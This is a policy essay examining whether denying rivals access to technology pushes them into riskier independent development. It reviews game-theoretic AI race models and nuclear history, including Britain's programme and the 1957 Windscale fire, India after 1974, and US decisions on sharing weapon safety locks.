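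If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's version is too weak to win, the laggard waits to deploy until it catches up with the leader, so in this case catching up raises the risk. If both enmity and the cruder version's performance are low enough, both states wait until the technology is safe.

Stafford and colleagues proved this for certain ranges of the other quantities and checked many more by computer. They found a similar pattern with three states. A single leader with two laggards is safest when enmity or the cruder version's performance is low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. One can therefore infer little about safety from the number of developers without also knowing how far apart and how hostile they are.

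This qualifies the case for restriction. A restriction may produce the most dangerous laggard if it leaves a hostile rival somewhat behind but still able to deploy something effective. A weaker or much stronger restriction might be safer. But Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their model as advice to narrow or widen gaps, since lowering enmity may work better than either and, in the model, never increases the risk.

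Sharing safety research can also make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version when its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard holds back, and above 20 per cent the leader does too. Research that cut the risk from just over 20 to just under 17 per cent would lead both states to start using a technology they had been avoiding, which would raise the overall chance of disaster. A larger improvement would avoid this, and when enmity is high even a modest one is more likely to help, because the states would deploy anyway.

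Some experimental evidence suggests that laggards take more risks. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also responded to their opponent's previous move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind. A safe move costs money and brings one step of progress, while an unsafe move brings one and a half steps and increases the player's own risk of a setback. The race lasts nine rounds on average, but nobody knows when it will end. Players in such games risk only their own winnings and answer to no engineers, regulators or customers, so the result is at most suggestive of how real laboratories would behave.

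### Sharing older knowledge in exchange for restraint

Access can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain between two states, a leader and a laggard that is *G* discoveries behind. Each period goes as follows.

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. It also causes a failure with probability φ, and each failure costs both states λ.
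3. Each discovery that advances the frontier has a probability θ of being the breakthrough that ends the race.
4. If the race goes on, the state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

Each period, a discovery is worth α/2 to each state if both have it, and α to the leader if only the leader has it. After the breakthrough, the winner gains τ in every period and the other state loses κ. The states discount each future period by a factor δ.

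Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it shares one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant, but it doesn't share the final breakthrough. If the laggard starts research or the leader fails to share, the deal ends for good and the states go back to racing. Only this threat enforces the deal, since neither side can appeal to a court.

Both states can gain. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Because only one state is experimenting, there are also half as many failures. States in the model don't choose a level of safety, so the safety benefit comes entirely from having one active developer instead of two.

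Stafford and Trager worked through a case in which research yields a discovery 40 per cent of the time (ν = 0.4) and one frontier discovery in ten is the breakthrough (θ = 0.1). Each state that does research causes both sides an expected loss of 0.25 a period (λφ), and each discovery is worth 0.9 a period in total (α). After the breakthrough the winner receives 1 a period (τ) and the loser pays 4 (κ). The discount factor δ is 0.95. The results depend on the gap:

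- At a gap of 1, the laggard refuses, because it has too good a chance of winning the race.
- At a gap of 2, both states accept.
- At a gap of 3 or more, the leader refuses, because it is likely to win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries.

In this case, research is worthwhile even for a state that is three discoveries behind and has no hope of winning. A new discovery brings it 0.45 a period from then on, which is worth 8.55 today. Each period of research has a 40 per cent chance of success, so it yields about 3.4 on average, compared with a cost of 1.25 that includes the expected damage from the state's own failures. The leader's refusal therefore leads to a race that lasts until somebody makes the breakthrough.

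Whether the bargain works also depends on how much better winning is than losing. With the figures above, the difference is worth 5 a period, or 100 once the states add up and discount all later periods. If κ falls from 4 to 1, the total is only 40, and the bargain fails at every gap. The laggard would accept at any distance, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to share in exchange for the laggard's restraint. If small advances are worth little, a distant laggard drops out without any deal. If failures are damaging enough, the leader will share however far ahead it is.

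Stafford and Trager also found that the leader can sometimes pay the laggard to stop, including in some cases where sharing knowledge would fail. But because the laggard learns nothing, the gap keeps growing, and the leader has less and less reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it preserves the laggard's ability to return to the race.

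This distinction matters for AI because API access is more like payment than like shared knowledge. Stafford and Trager mention API access only in a footnote to their discussion of payments, as another way to compensate a laggard, and don't model it. A country that uses a foreign model through an API gets the benefits but learns little about how to build one, except by distillation. The longer it relies on the service, the less it can threaten if the supplier cuts it off. API access may therefore be a weak inducement to a government that thinks several years ahead. Older weights or training methods would be a stronger inducement, but also more dangerous to hand over if the recipient broke the deal.

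The bargain can survive some cheating. In one extension of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research in secret, and in another, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. The bargain still holds for some parameter values in both, but in fewer cases when the laggard can hide its research. The paper's real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

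### Whether a leader uses its lead

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a leader with room to be careful will be careful. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms can change speed at any time, shows when this assumption fails. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. The risk grows as the gap widens, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

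If the hazard is low, both firms race at full speed whatever the gap between them. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and a leader will get only so far ahead of safety research before it pauses, until either safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels both outcomes are possible. Two firms exactly level with safety research do better by both keeping pace with it than by both racing if the hazard is at least

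(1 − g) × b

where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and *b* is the rate at which profits grow when both race. If safety research moves at half speed and profits would grow by 10 per cent a year, the threshold is a hazard of 5 per cent a year.

A lead won by restricting a rival's access therefore improves safety only if the leader thinks the danger is large enough to justify pausing. Otherwise, the leader takes the extra profit and keeps going. Even if the leader does pause, the rival continues at full speed, which shrinks the lead.

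Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, the loser of the race gets almost nothing and suffers any catastrophe just as the winner does. Each player expects its rival to deploy anyway, so the harm from a catastrophe is the same whether that player deploys or waits, and increasing the harm deters nobody. Tan differs from Fudenberg and Koh mainly on whether holding back reduces the danger, since firms in their model can lower the risk by pausing.

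One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, so that coming second is less terrible. Access to the leader's models would be a modest way to do this, and a ban removes it. As with enmity in the older model, a restriction can make the race more dangerous without adding a developer, if it persuades the laggard that losing means permanent exclusion.

### Where AI companies differ from the players

Most of these models assume a race with one finish line and one winner. AI companies release new systems every few months, and several can make money at the same time, so a small lead matters less than it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. This should weaken the incentive to take extreme risks for speed. It also gives companies many more chances to release something too early, and it makes the conduct of developers in third or fourth place matter.

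In the models, safety is also a single quantity, and more of it means slower development. This fits practices such as delaying a release for further testing, but it fits others poorly, since guarding the weights from theft may slow a company very little, and many customers want a model that reliably refuses harmful requests. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a one-for-one trade-off between safety and performance is restrictive.

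Developers' capabilities also depend on one another. A laggard can distil a leader's model or learn from published weights, so it gains from some of the leader's progress. A restriction that stops this could widen the lead without slowing anyone's own research. If such a restriction can be enforced, the case for it is stronger than the simple model suggests.

It is also unclear whether the United States and China are in the same race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an American attempt to reach superintelligence first would put pressure on safety, but that China does not yet appear determined to race towards it. If this is right, race models that assume both sides already want the same decisive prize overstate the present danger. Trying to shut China out could make those models more accurate by convincing its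 government that the prize is worth racing for.

Some models assume that the follower is less careful. In one scenario, the follower starts six months behind the leader, and its safety knowledge grows at half the leader's rate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which presents the scenario, states that this difference is an assumption. The assumption may be reasonable, but a model that starts from it is not evidence that independent development weakens safety norms.

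None of these models explains why a new developer appears. Armstrong and colleagues set the number of teams in advance, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the states in their model cannot stay out of the race. The models can show how one more developer would affect the race, but whether exclusion produces that developer depends on the costs, fallbacks and fears behind the decision to build.

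## Britain's nuclear programme after the United States ended cooperation in 1946

In 1946 the United States stopped sharing nuclear technology with Britain, its closest wartime partner. Britain built its own atomic bomb, tested it in 1952, and in 1957 had a serious fire in one of the two reactors that made plutonium for its weapons. Exclusion appears to have led to independent development, which in turn led to an accident, and this would support the whole claim.

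### From partner to outsider

Britain took the atomic bomb seriously before the United States did. In July 1941 the government's Maud committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in two years. But Britain lacked the resources to build one while fighting a war. According to Brown's chapter on American and British nuclear cooperation, the responsible minister, Sir John Anderson, told Churchill that the necessary plants were out of the question. In August 1943 Britain merged its project with the American one. British scientists then worked on uranium enrichment and on bomb design at Los Alamos, but only their leader, James Chadwick, could visit the American reactors that made plutonium.

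Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in 1944 to continue their nuclear partnership after the war. Roosevelt died the following April, and the agreement did not bind his successor. American officials could not find their copy, which someone had filed with a naval aide's papers, apparently thinking that Tube Alloys, the project's code name, related to naval guns.

In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum, reproduced in State Department papers, calling for "full and effective cooperation". In April 1946 Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that the memorandum did not oblige the United States to help Britain build an atomic plant. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946) shows that the governments were still arguing in May about what the phrase meant.

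Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, which barred even allies from receiving "restricted data" about nuclear technology. Truman signed it on 1 August, and it took effect on 1 January 1947. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written a few days earlier. On 8 January, a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb.

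Cooperation returned slowly. In 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada adopted an arrangement for exchanging some information, which American officials described in State Department files as informal and interim. *Britain, Canada, U.S. Share Atomic Secrets*, a 1948 newspaper report in Papers Past, says the arrangement excluded weapons. Britain tested its first fully successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to resume cooperation on weapons.

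### How far the ban caused the bomb

Britain began planning a bomb programme before the McMahon Act ended collaboration with the United States. Attlee set up a committee to consider such a programme on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. On 18 December, a month after Truman had signed the promise of full cooperation and seven months before he signed the Act, the committee approved a plant to make plutonium for fifteen bombs a year. *The story of the Windscale Piles* (Hampshire, 2022) gives the usual explanation, that Britain felt it had to go its own way once the Act had ended collaboration, which is too simple given these dates.

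The Americans had shared little since the end of the war, so ministers may already have been preparing for a ban. They also wanted a bomb for reasons that no amount of shared information would have removed. Attlee later wrote that Britain needed its own bomb because, before NATO existed, the United States might have withdrawn from Europe. Others cared about status. In October 1946 ministers were about to reject a uranium enrichment plant as too expensive when the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, arrived late, annoyed at how his American counterpart had talked to him. Bevin insisted on having a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack flying on top of it."

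The British also wanted American cooperation largely to make bombs of their own. Full access to American knowledge would probably have brought a British bomb sooner. The chance that Britain would build with full access (*p₀*) was already high, so the Act can have added little to it.

Negotiations in 1949 give some evidence of what might have changed Britain's mind. The Independent describes a top-secret record from that February in which General Eisenhower proposed that Britain abandon its atomic programme in return for a number of bombs. Britain refused. According to State Department files, the general manager of the US Atomic Energy Commission said in talks that December that Britain had initially suggested having substantially all the facilities in Britain.

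Within days, however, the British position seemed to have softened. Papers Past's *Partnership In Atomic Weapons*, a report from Washington dated 12 December, reported that Britain and Canada were willing to give up making bombs if the Americans relaxed their secrecy rules. According to TIME, Britain proposed leaving production to the United States for at least three years while continuing its own research, in return for a full exchange of information and the storage of some bombs in Britain. Several senior American officials opposed a deal, and the talks failed after the British authorities arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at their own research establishment, as a Soviet spy in February 1950.

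Britain therefore refused to stop in exchange for finished weapons but came close to accepting a deal that included knowledge. Stafford and Trager's model would predict this for a laggard that does not want to become dependent. Britain's response also suggests that exclusion mattered by 1949, though it affected whether Britain continued to produce bombs more than whether it started.

### What exclusion changed

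Britain spent £44 million on building nuclear weapons facilities between January 1946 and March 1953. Some of that money paid for plants that duplicated American ones, but Britain would have had to pay for reactors anyway if it insisted on making its own plutonium. The ban's greater effect was probably delay. Britain's first test came five years and nine months after the decision to build, and a deal in 1949 could have put American bombs in Britain well before then. Lack of knowledge caused only part of the delay, since Britain was also short of money and skilled workers. The Soviet Union, which the Americans had never admitted to the project, tested a bomb three years before Britain did, with the help of spies, including Fuchs.

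The new weapon was soon out of date. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb a month after the British atomic test, and Britain took another five years to match it.

British scientists had helped to design the American plutonium bomb, so they copied it as closely as they could. They knew much less about the reactors. The American reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, used water for cooling, and a British version would have needed about 30 million gallons of exceptionally pure water a day. A sudden loss of that water would have sped up the chain reaction and could have melted the core. The Americans therefore kept such reactors at least 50 miles from any town of more than 50,000 people, a rule that would have limited Britain to sites in the north and west of Scotland.

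The engineers chose gas cooling instead. They preferred helium, but most of it came from the United States, which under the McMahon Act would not supply it for making weapons. They settled on air, which fans blew through the core and out of a 410-foot chimney. The Act thus directly affected the design of the reactor that later caught fire, but air was also attractive for other reasons. Christopher Hinton, who ran the construction programme, estimated that doing without water would cut costs by 40 per cent, and the reactors would be quicker to build. Because air cooling seemed safe, Britain could also drop the requirement for a remote site. It built both reactors, which engineers then called piles, at Windscale on the coast of north-west England.

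### What the designers knew about Wigner energy

Each Windscale pile contained about 2,000 tons of graphite, which slows neutrons down so that they can sustain a chain reaction. The neutrons also knock carbon atoms out of place in the crystal. The displaced atoms store energy, an effect the physicist Eugene Wigner discovered while working on the American wartime project. If the graphite becomes hot enough, the atoms slip back and release this stored energy, called Wigner energy, as heat. That heat can warm the surrounding graphite and release more energy, so the temperature may rise quickly even when the reactor is shut down.

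Operators can release the energy deliberately by heating the graphite above about 250°C and letting the release spread gradually through the core. This is called annealing.

The British knew before they built the piles that radiation makes graphite expand. In 1946 Lord Portal, the head of the programme, heard that this expansion had almost shut down the reactors at Hanford. Walter Zinn, director of an American laboratory, visited in 1948 and explained that irradiated graphite expands in a different direction from the one the British had assumed. Their engineers recalculated, found that the design would not work, and changed it, even though workers were already machining the blocks. Edward Teller, another visitor from the American programme, warned that a release of Wigner energy might set fire to the fuel, and a British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos gave a similar warning about the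 control rods. The British scientists still considered the risk slight compared with that of a water-cooled reactor.

So the British had been told of the danger but had little experience running a large graphite reactor. In May 1952 one of the piles heated up while shut down, and in September the other did the same. Investigators concluded that Wigner energy was responsible. Closing the piles would have delayed the weapons programme by up to four years, so the operators began annealing them regularly.

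Contact with the Americans also led, partly by accident, to the most useful safety feature at Windscale. John Cockcroft, the head of Britain's Harwell research establishment, learned on a visit to Oak Ridge that staff had found particles of uranium oxide near the reactor there. He ordered filters for the Windscale chimneys. Builders had already put up the first 70 feet of one chimney, so the filters had to go at the top, and workers called them Cockcroft's Follies. The Oak Ridge particles turned out to have come from a chemical plant, not the reactor, but in the 1957 fire the filters caught about 95 per cent of the radioactive dust. With closer contact, the British might have learned of more such ideas. But a British physicist, Terence Price, had also suggested filters, and a meeting had dismissed the idea without recording it in the minutes.

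### Haste and the fire

In 1955 Churchill publicly committed Britain to building a hydrogen bomb. The scientists needed tritium, a form of hydrogen, but the prospect of a test ban from 1958 left them no time to build a new reactor to make it. They instead put cartridges of lithium and magnesium, both of which burn easily, into the Windscale piles. Technical staff warned about the new loads, but managers overruled them.

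Exclusion added to this pressure because Britain had no American designs to speed up its work and hoped that having its own hydrogen bomb would persuade the Americans to resume cooperation. But Britain also wanted the bomb as a mark of great-power status, and it could have faced the same test-ban deadline even with American help.

The operators became less cautious about annealing. They first annealed each pile every 20,000 megawatt-hours of operation, then every 30,000, and finally every 40,000. Scientists from Harwell attended only the first two or three times. When one round of heating did not release enough energy, the operators could apply another. In 1954 and 1955 they waited 24 hours before reheating and made sure that every temperature reading was falling. In 1956 they reheated when all but one of the readings were falling. On 8 October 1957, with most of the readings falling, the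 physicist on duty restarted Pile No. 1 about seven hours after shutting it down.

The pile had 3,440 fuel channels, but the operators had only 66 instruments to measure the graphite's temperature during a release. On 10 October, they opened a plug and saw glowing metal. The fire spread to about 120 channels. Staff tried to push the fuel out with steel rods and scaffolding poles, then pumped in carbon dioxide, which had little effect. On the morning of 11 October they used water, despite the risk of a hydrogen explosion, and by the next day the fire was out.

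*Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (2024) puts the release of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope that collects in the thyroid gland, at 1,800 terabecquerels, three times an older estimate. The authorities destroyed about a month's milk from some 200 square miles. Earlier calculations suggested around 100 eventual deaths from cancer, but according to the review *Airborne Radioiodine* (2026), studies up to 2020 found no statistically significant rise in thyroid cancer among the people most exposed.

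### The official findings and the dispute over blame

Sir William Penney, who had led the design of the British bomb, chaired the inquiry. The abstract of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* records that the committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits in just over a week. The committee concluded that the main cause was the second heating, which the operators had applied too soon and too rapidly. It strongly criticised technical and organisational deficiencies but praised the response to the fire.

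The public got a less complete account. The government published a White Paper in November 1957, but the inquiry's own report stayed classified until 1988 and the 234 pages of transcripts for longer, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Windscale Incident*. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that the accident had happened during routine maintenance, not a special experiment (Hansard, 1957). He was right that the annealing was routine, but the pile also contained cartridges for the hydrogen bomb. A second official report followed in July 1958, which Hansard (1986) describes as a technical evaluation of the piles' design and operation and of the release of Wigner energy.

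The White Paper criticised some of the Windscale staff. Times Higher Education's *No stranger to fall-out* reports that Lorna Arnold, a historian who worked with the nuclear industry's closed papers for three decades, contradicts the White Paper in her book *Windscale 1957*. The case against blaming the operators is strong, since they had few instruments, and these were placed to suit the original pattern of heat in the core. The tritium cartridges had changed that pattern, so the instruments missed some of the hottest places.

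It is also unclear what burned first. On the day, the evidence seemed to point to a burst lithium-magnesium cartridge, which would make the demand for tritium more directly responsible. The inquiry emphasised the second heating, which makes procedure more important. Later inspections found that the graphite had not caught fire, although staff at the time thought it was burning. None of these explanations depends on ignorance of Wigner energy, because the operators were trying to release it when the fire began.

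Exclusion more clearly affected what the government said after the accident. Macmillan feared that it would harm nuclear relations with the Americans, and his government heavily censored reports about it. His grandson later suggested that Congress might have blocked the 1958 agreement if it had known how reckless the British had been. A country that hopes to regain access has a reason to hide its accidents, and hiding them makes it harder for others to learn from them.

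### Isolation or the era

No programme similar in size to Windscale had full American help, so no direct comparison can separate the effect of Britain's isolation from that of the period. The nearest comparison is the American programme itself, which was richer and had started earlier.

By one measure, Britain had a worse reactor safety record in the 1950s than the United States. *Airborne Radioiodine* lists only four reactor accidents that released enough radioactive iodine to matter for public health. Britain's Windscale accident is the only one from the 1950s, and the others are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

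But the list leaves out smaller accidents and releases from other kinds of plant. In 1955 part of the core of an experimental American reactor in Idaho melted, and in 1961 an accident at a small army reactor nearby killed three operators. In December 1949 Hanford deliberately released about 300 terabecquerels of iodine-131 from its chemical plant in a secret military test, roughly a sixth of the Windscale total. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, told the British in 1946 that he would not be surprised if someone called to tell him that one of the Hanford piles had "gone up." The Americans relied heavily on remote sites to limit the harm from such an accident.

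Eleven days before the Windscale fire, a tank of liquid waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium works in the Urals after its cooling failed. The international scale for nuclear accidents ranks the explosion at level 6 out of 7, one level above Windscale. The Soviet Union was also cut off from American technology, so this accident does not establish whether isolation or the era was to blame. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were all hurrying to make weapons in secret.

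The United States had the most nuclear knowledge and still took serious risks with the public, which suggests that much of the carelessness was typical of the era. Isolation may account for part of the difference in outcome, because it left Britain lacking helium and operating experience. But even with full American cooperation, Britain would still have been crowded, short of money and in a hurry.

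### The states that did not build

Denying Britain access did not stop it from building a bomb, so its case alone gives a biased picture of denial. By a common rough estimate, about 40 states have had the technical means to build nuclear weapons. Nine have them now, and South Africa built some and later dismantled them. Around three-quarters of capable states therefore never acquired a bomb, even though hardly any of them had access to another country's weapons technology.

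Canada, the closest comparison with Britain, had taken part in the wartime project, had uranium and working reactors, and lost access under the same Act, but it never built a bomb. Losing access therefore cannot have been enough on its own to make a country build one, even a country that already had much of the knowledge. Britain had stronger reasons to want a bomb, and the scientists it had sent to Los Alamos brought back much of what it needed to know.

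*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) casts doubt on the idea that there are few nuclear states because denial works. It draws on the history of gas centrifuges in twenty countries. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the isotope used in bombs. Kemp argues that nearly every state could make the basic 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports from the study that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. According to MIT News, Kemp found that existing policies would not have stopped the historical programmes.

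A small enrichment plant would fit in a school cafeteria and could make enough uranium for one bomb a year. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), citing Kemp's article, estimates that such a plant could have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. That is much less than a capable state would spend on a serious weapons programme, so if Kemp is right, most states without a bomb did not want one enough to build it. Some had American protection, and many accepted the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kemp concludes that policy should focus more on states' motives.

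Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, praises the study but doubts that one article can settle an argument about supply and demand that has divided American nuclear experts since 1945. Controls may also have worked earlier, since Kemp accepts that access to technology was a real constraint until the 1970s and 1980s. They could therefore have delayed proliferation by several decades, during which alliances and treaties gave states other reasons not to build nuclear weapons.

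Controls on frontier AI may lose their effect differently from controls on centrifuges. Kemp attributes the loss of control over centrifuges to states becoming more capable while the technology needed for a bomb stayed the same. Copying an old AI model also costs an excluded developer less each year, but the frontier keeps advancing, much as the hydrogen bomb surpassed Britain's first weapon within a month.

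## Nuclear technology shared on conditions and safety devices withheld

In December 1953, President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States would share civil nuclear technology with much of the world, under a policy known as Atoms for Peace. Seven years earlier, the country had closed its nuclear programme even to Britain. Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Eisenhower feared an unregulated spread of nuclear power would help more countries make weapons, and thought it safer to share the technology under strict rules.

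The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civil nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons. Its checks, called safeguards, combine inspections with detailed accounts of nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA helps them run it safely. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament.

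Suppliers add conditions of their own. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* lists those that American law requires, including physical protection of nuclear material and a ban on enriching or reprocessing American-supplied material without consent. (Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel.)

Under this bargain, a country that builds a bomb may lose its civil supplies, which discourages it from building one. But civil work also trains people and produces material that a weapons programme can use, which makes a bomb easier to build. Political scientists disagree about which effect is larger.

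### Civil reactors and weapons programmes

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that civil nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. Even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, had this effect. Fuhrmann measured help by the cooperation agreements that countries had signed. His *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* used more than 2,000 such agreements from 1950 to 2000 to study why suppliers offer help, and found little sign that concern about proliferation guided them. Sharing may therefore have been less conditional in practice than its formal terms suggested.

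Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted power reactors instead of agreements and reached a different conclusion. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 per cent chance a year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20 per cent for other countries. The higher figure reflects only four cases in 780 observations, each covering one country in one year, though the difference seems to support Fuhrmann. When only running reactors are counted, countries with one had a slightly lower chance than those without, at 0.17 per cent against 0.25.

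Industrial countries are more likely to have reactors and are also better able to make bombs, so a simple comparison can mislead. Miller ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for such differences. Seven of the estimated effects were negative, and none was distinguishable from zero at the usual 95 per cent level. In one of the two models with a positive effect, a nuclear energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40 per cent, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven. Miller acknowledges that the tests have little statistical power because weapons programmes are rare, so the tests could have missed a moderate effect.

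The history of individual countries supports Miller more clearly. Twenty-eight countries had energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a bomb. Of those that pursued one after 1954, only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and scholars dispute whether Argentina wanted a weapon. An energy programme made little difference to whether a country that pursued the bomb got it. Four of the nine countries with a programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one.

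Miller gives two political reasons for this. Energy programmes attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and they depend on imports that suppliers can stop. Only twelve countries make fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of them belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly blocked sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or got stricter safeguards on them.

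The two findings conflict less than they appear to. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. They could have gained training and research equipment without becoming dependent on foreign fuel. Help that teaches skills may therefore encourage weapons programmes more than help that keeps a country dependent on foreign suppliers.

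A country without civil nuclear help can also be harder to watch. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology and few outsiders noticed. In a 1983 report, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and judged that Iraq would depend on a foreign reactor. North Korea secretly began building a reactor suited to making plutonium, and American intelligence first noticed it two years later.

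Neither Fuhrmann nor Miller measured how refusal affects a country that wants help. Many countries without reactors never tried to buy one, so they are a poor stand-in for countries that suppliers turned away. India is more informative because it had access and then lost it.

### India after 1974

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium in it came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes and called the test a peaceful explosion. It had refused to sign the NPT. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to the test. Miller notes that the United States made its exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities in 1978, and that the group adopted the same rule in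 1992. India would not accept the rule and lost most of its access to foreign reactors and fuel.

The cut-off cannot have caused the test, which came first, and India had planned to become self-reliant in nuclear technology since the 1950s. But the cut-off affected how India built its power stations. Canadian engineers had been helping with two reactors in Rajasthan. India finished the second without them, then built more reactors based on the same design. Progress was slow, and by 2000 India had less than 3,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity instead of the 10,000 the government had planned. By 2008 a shortage of uranium had left its reactors running at about half their capacity. Isolation did not stop the weapons programme, and India tested again in 1998.

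The ban also reduced what inspectors could see. Safeguards in India applied only to facilities that used foreign supplies, so they did not cover the reactors India built alone. By 2008 the IAEA could inspect only four of the 17 reactors in operation. This fits the claim that exclusion moves development outside the institutions, although India had chosen to stay out of the NPT before anyone excluded it.

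The effect on safety is harder to establish. The most serious accident at an Indian power reactor happened at Narora, in northern India, in March 1993. Two turbine blades broke, hydrogen leaked from the generator and caught fire, and the flames destroyed the power cables. The station had no electricity for about 17 hours. Operators kept the reactor cool with diesel-driven fire pumps, and it released no significant radiation.

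Isolation explains little of the failure at Narora because the relevant safety information had reached India, though better contact with foreign operators might have helped. A cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 had taught American engineers to keep backup cables apart. News of that fire was public, but Narora's designers still put backup cables close together without adequate fire barriers. The foreign company behind the turbine design had also warned the Indian manufacturer about the blades before the accident, but the operator had not replaced them. India's weak regulator probably mattered more than isolation. It answered to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also ran the department that built and operated the reactors.

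South Korea is a useful comparison because it bought Canadian reactors of the same family as India's and kept its access to foreign suppliers. It also had safety failures. In 2012 and 2013, investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts. India always had some access to outside safety advice, since it remained a member of the IAEA and joined the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members review one another's plants.

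In September 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some under construction, under safeguards by 2014, and kept its weapons. In 2012 it let an IAEA team review the operating safety of one of its plants for the first time. Renewed access brought more inspection and outside advice, but India's nuclear regulator still lacked independence. Critics of the exemption objected that India had received the benefits of the NPT without giving up nuclear weapons, and that imported uranium would free its domestic uranium for weapons.

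### Locks for other countries' weapons

Suppliers have also had to decide whether to help rivals make their nuclear weapons safer. The best-known safety device is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from setting off a weapon. Other methods protect against accidents. A weapon is one-point safe if its explosive can go off at any single point without causing a significant nuclear explosion. Insensitive explosives are much less likely to detonate in a fire or a crash.

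Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four American decisions about such help in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). The United States shared information with the Soviet Union in 1961–63 and Russia in 1994–2007, but withheld help from China in 1990–99 and Pakistan in 1998–2003. All four countries had nuclear weapons for most or all of those years, so none of the decisions was about whether a country would build its first bomb.

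Ding's explanation is based on how complex the method is. The Soviet Union needed little more than the idea of a coded lock. In December 1962 the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the American locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, add that early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

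Later methods were much harder to pass on. Designers built them into the warhead, so an engineer could not add them to another country's weapon by following a general description. Part of the necessary knowledge is tacit, learned through practice and impossible to write down fully. American chemists had the same problem when they tried to use confiscated German patents. Engineers can pass on tacit knowledge by working together, but with warheads this requires the recipient to reveal enough about its weapon for the helper to give useful advice.

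A recipient also has to trust the provider. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons. Pakistan accepted American equipment and training for guarding its nuclear sites, which carried less risk of this kind. A recipient cannot easily rule out a hidden switch in a finished device, but its engineers can check the work as they go if they help design it. Regular contact therefore transfers the skill and builds the trust a recipient needs before using it.

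Russian and American weapons scientists had such contact. They began visiting one another's laboratories in 1992, and a 1994 agreement between their governments let them exchange unclassified methods for warhead safety and security. Hecker says they worked as peers, which was easier because both countries had long experience. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, compared with about 45 for China.

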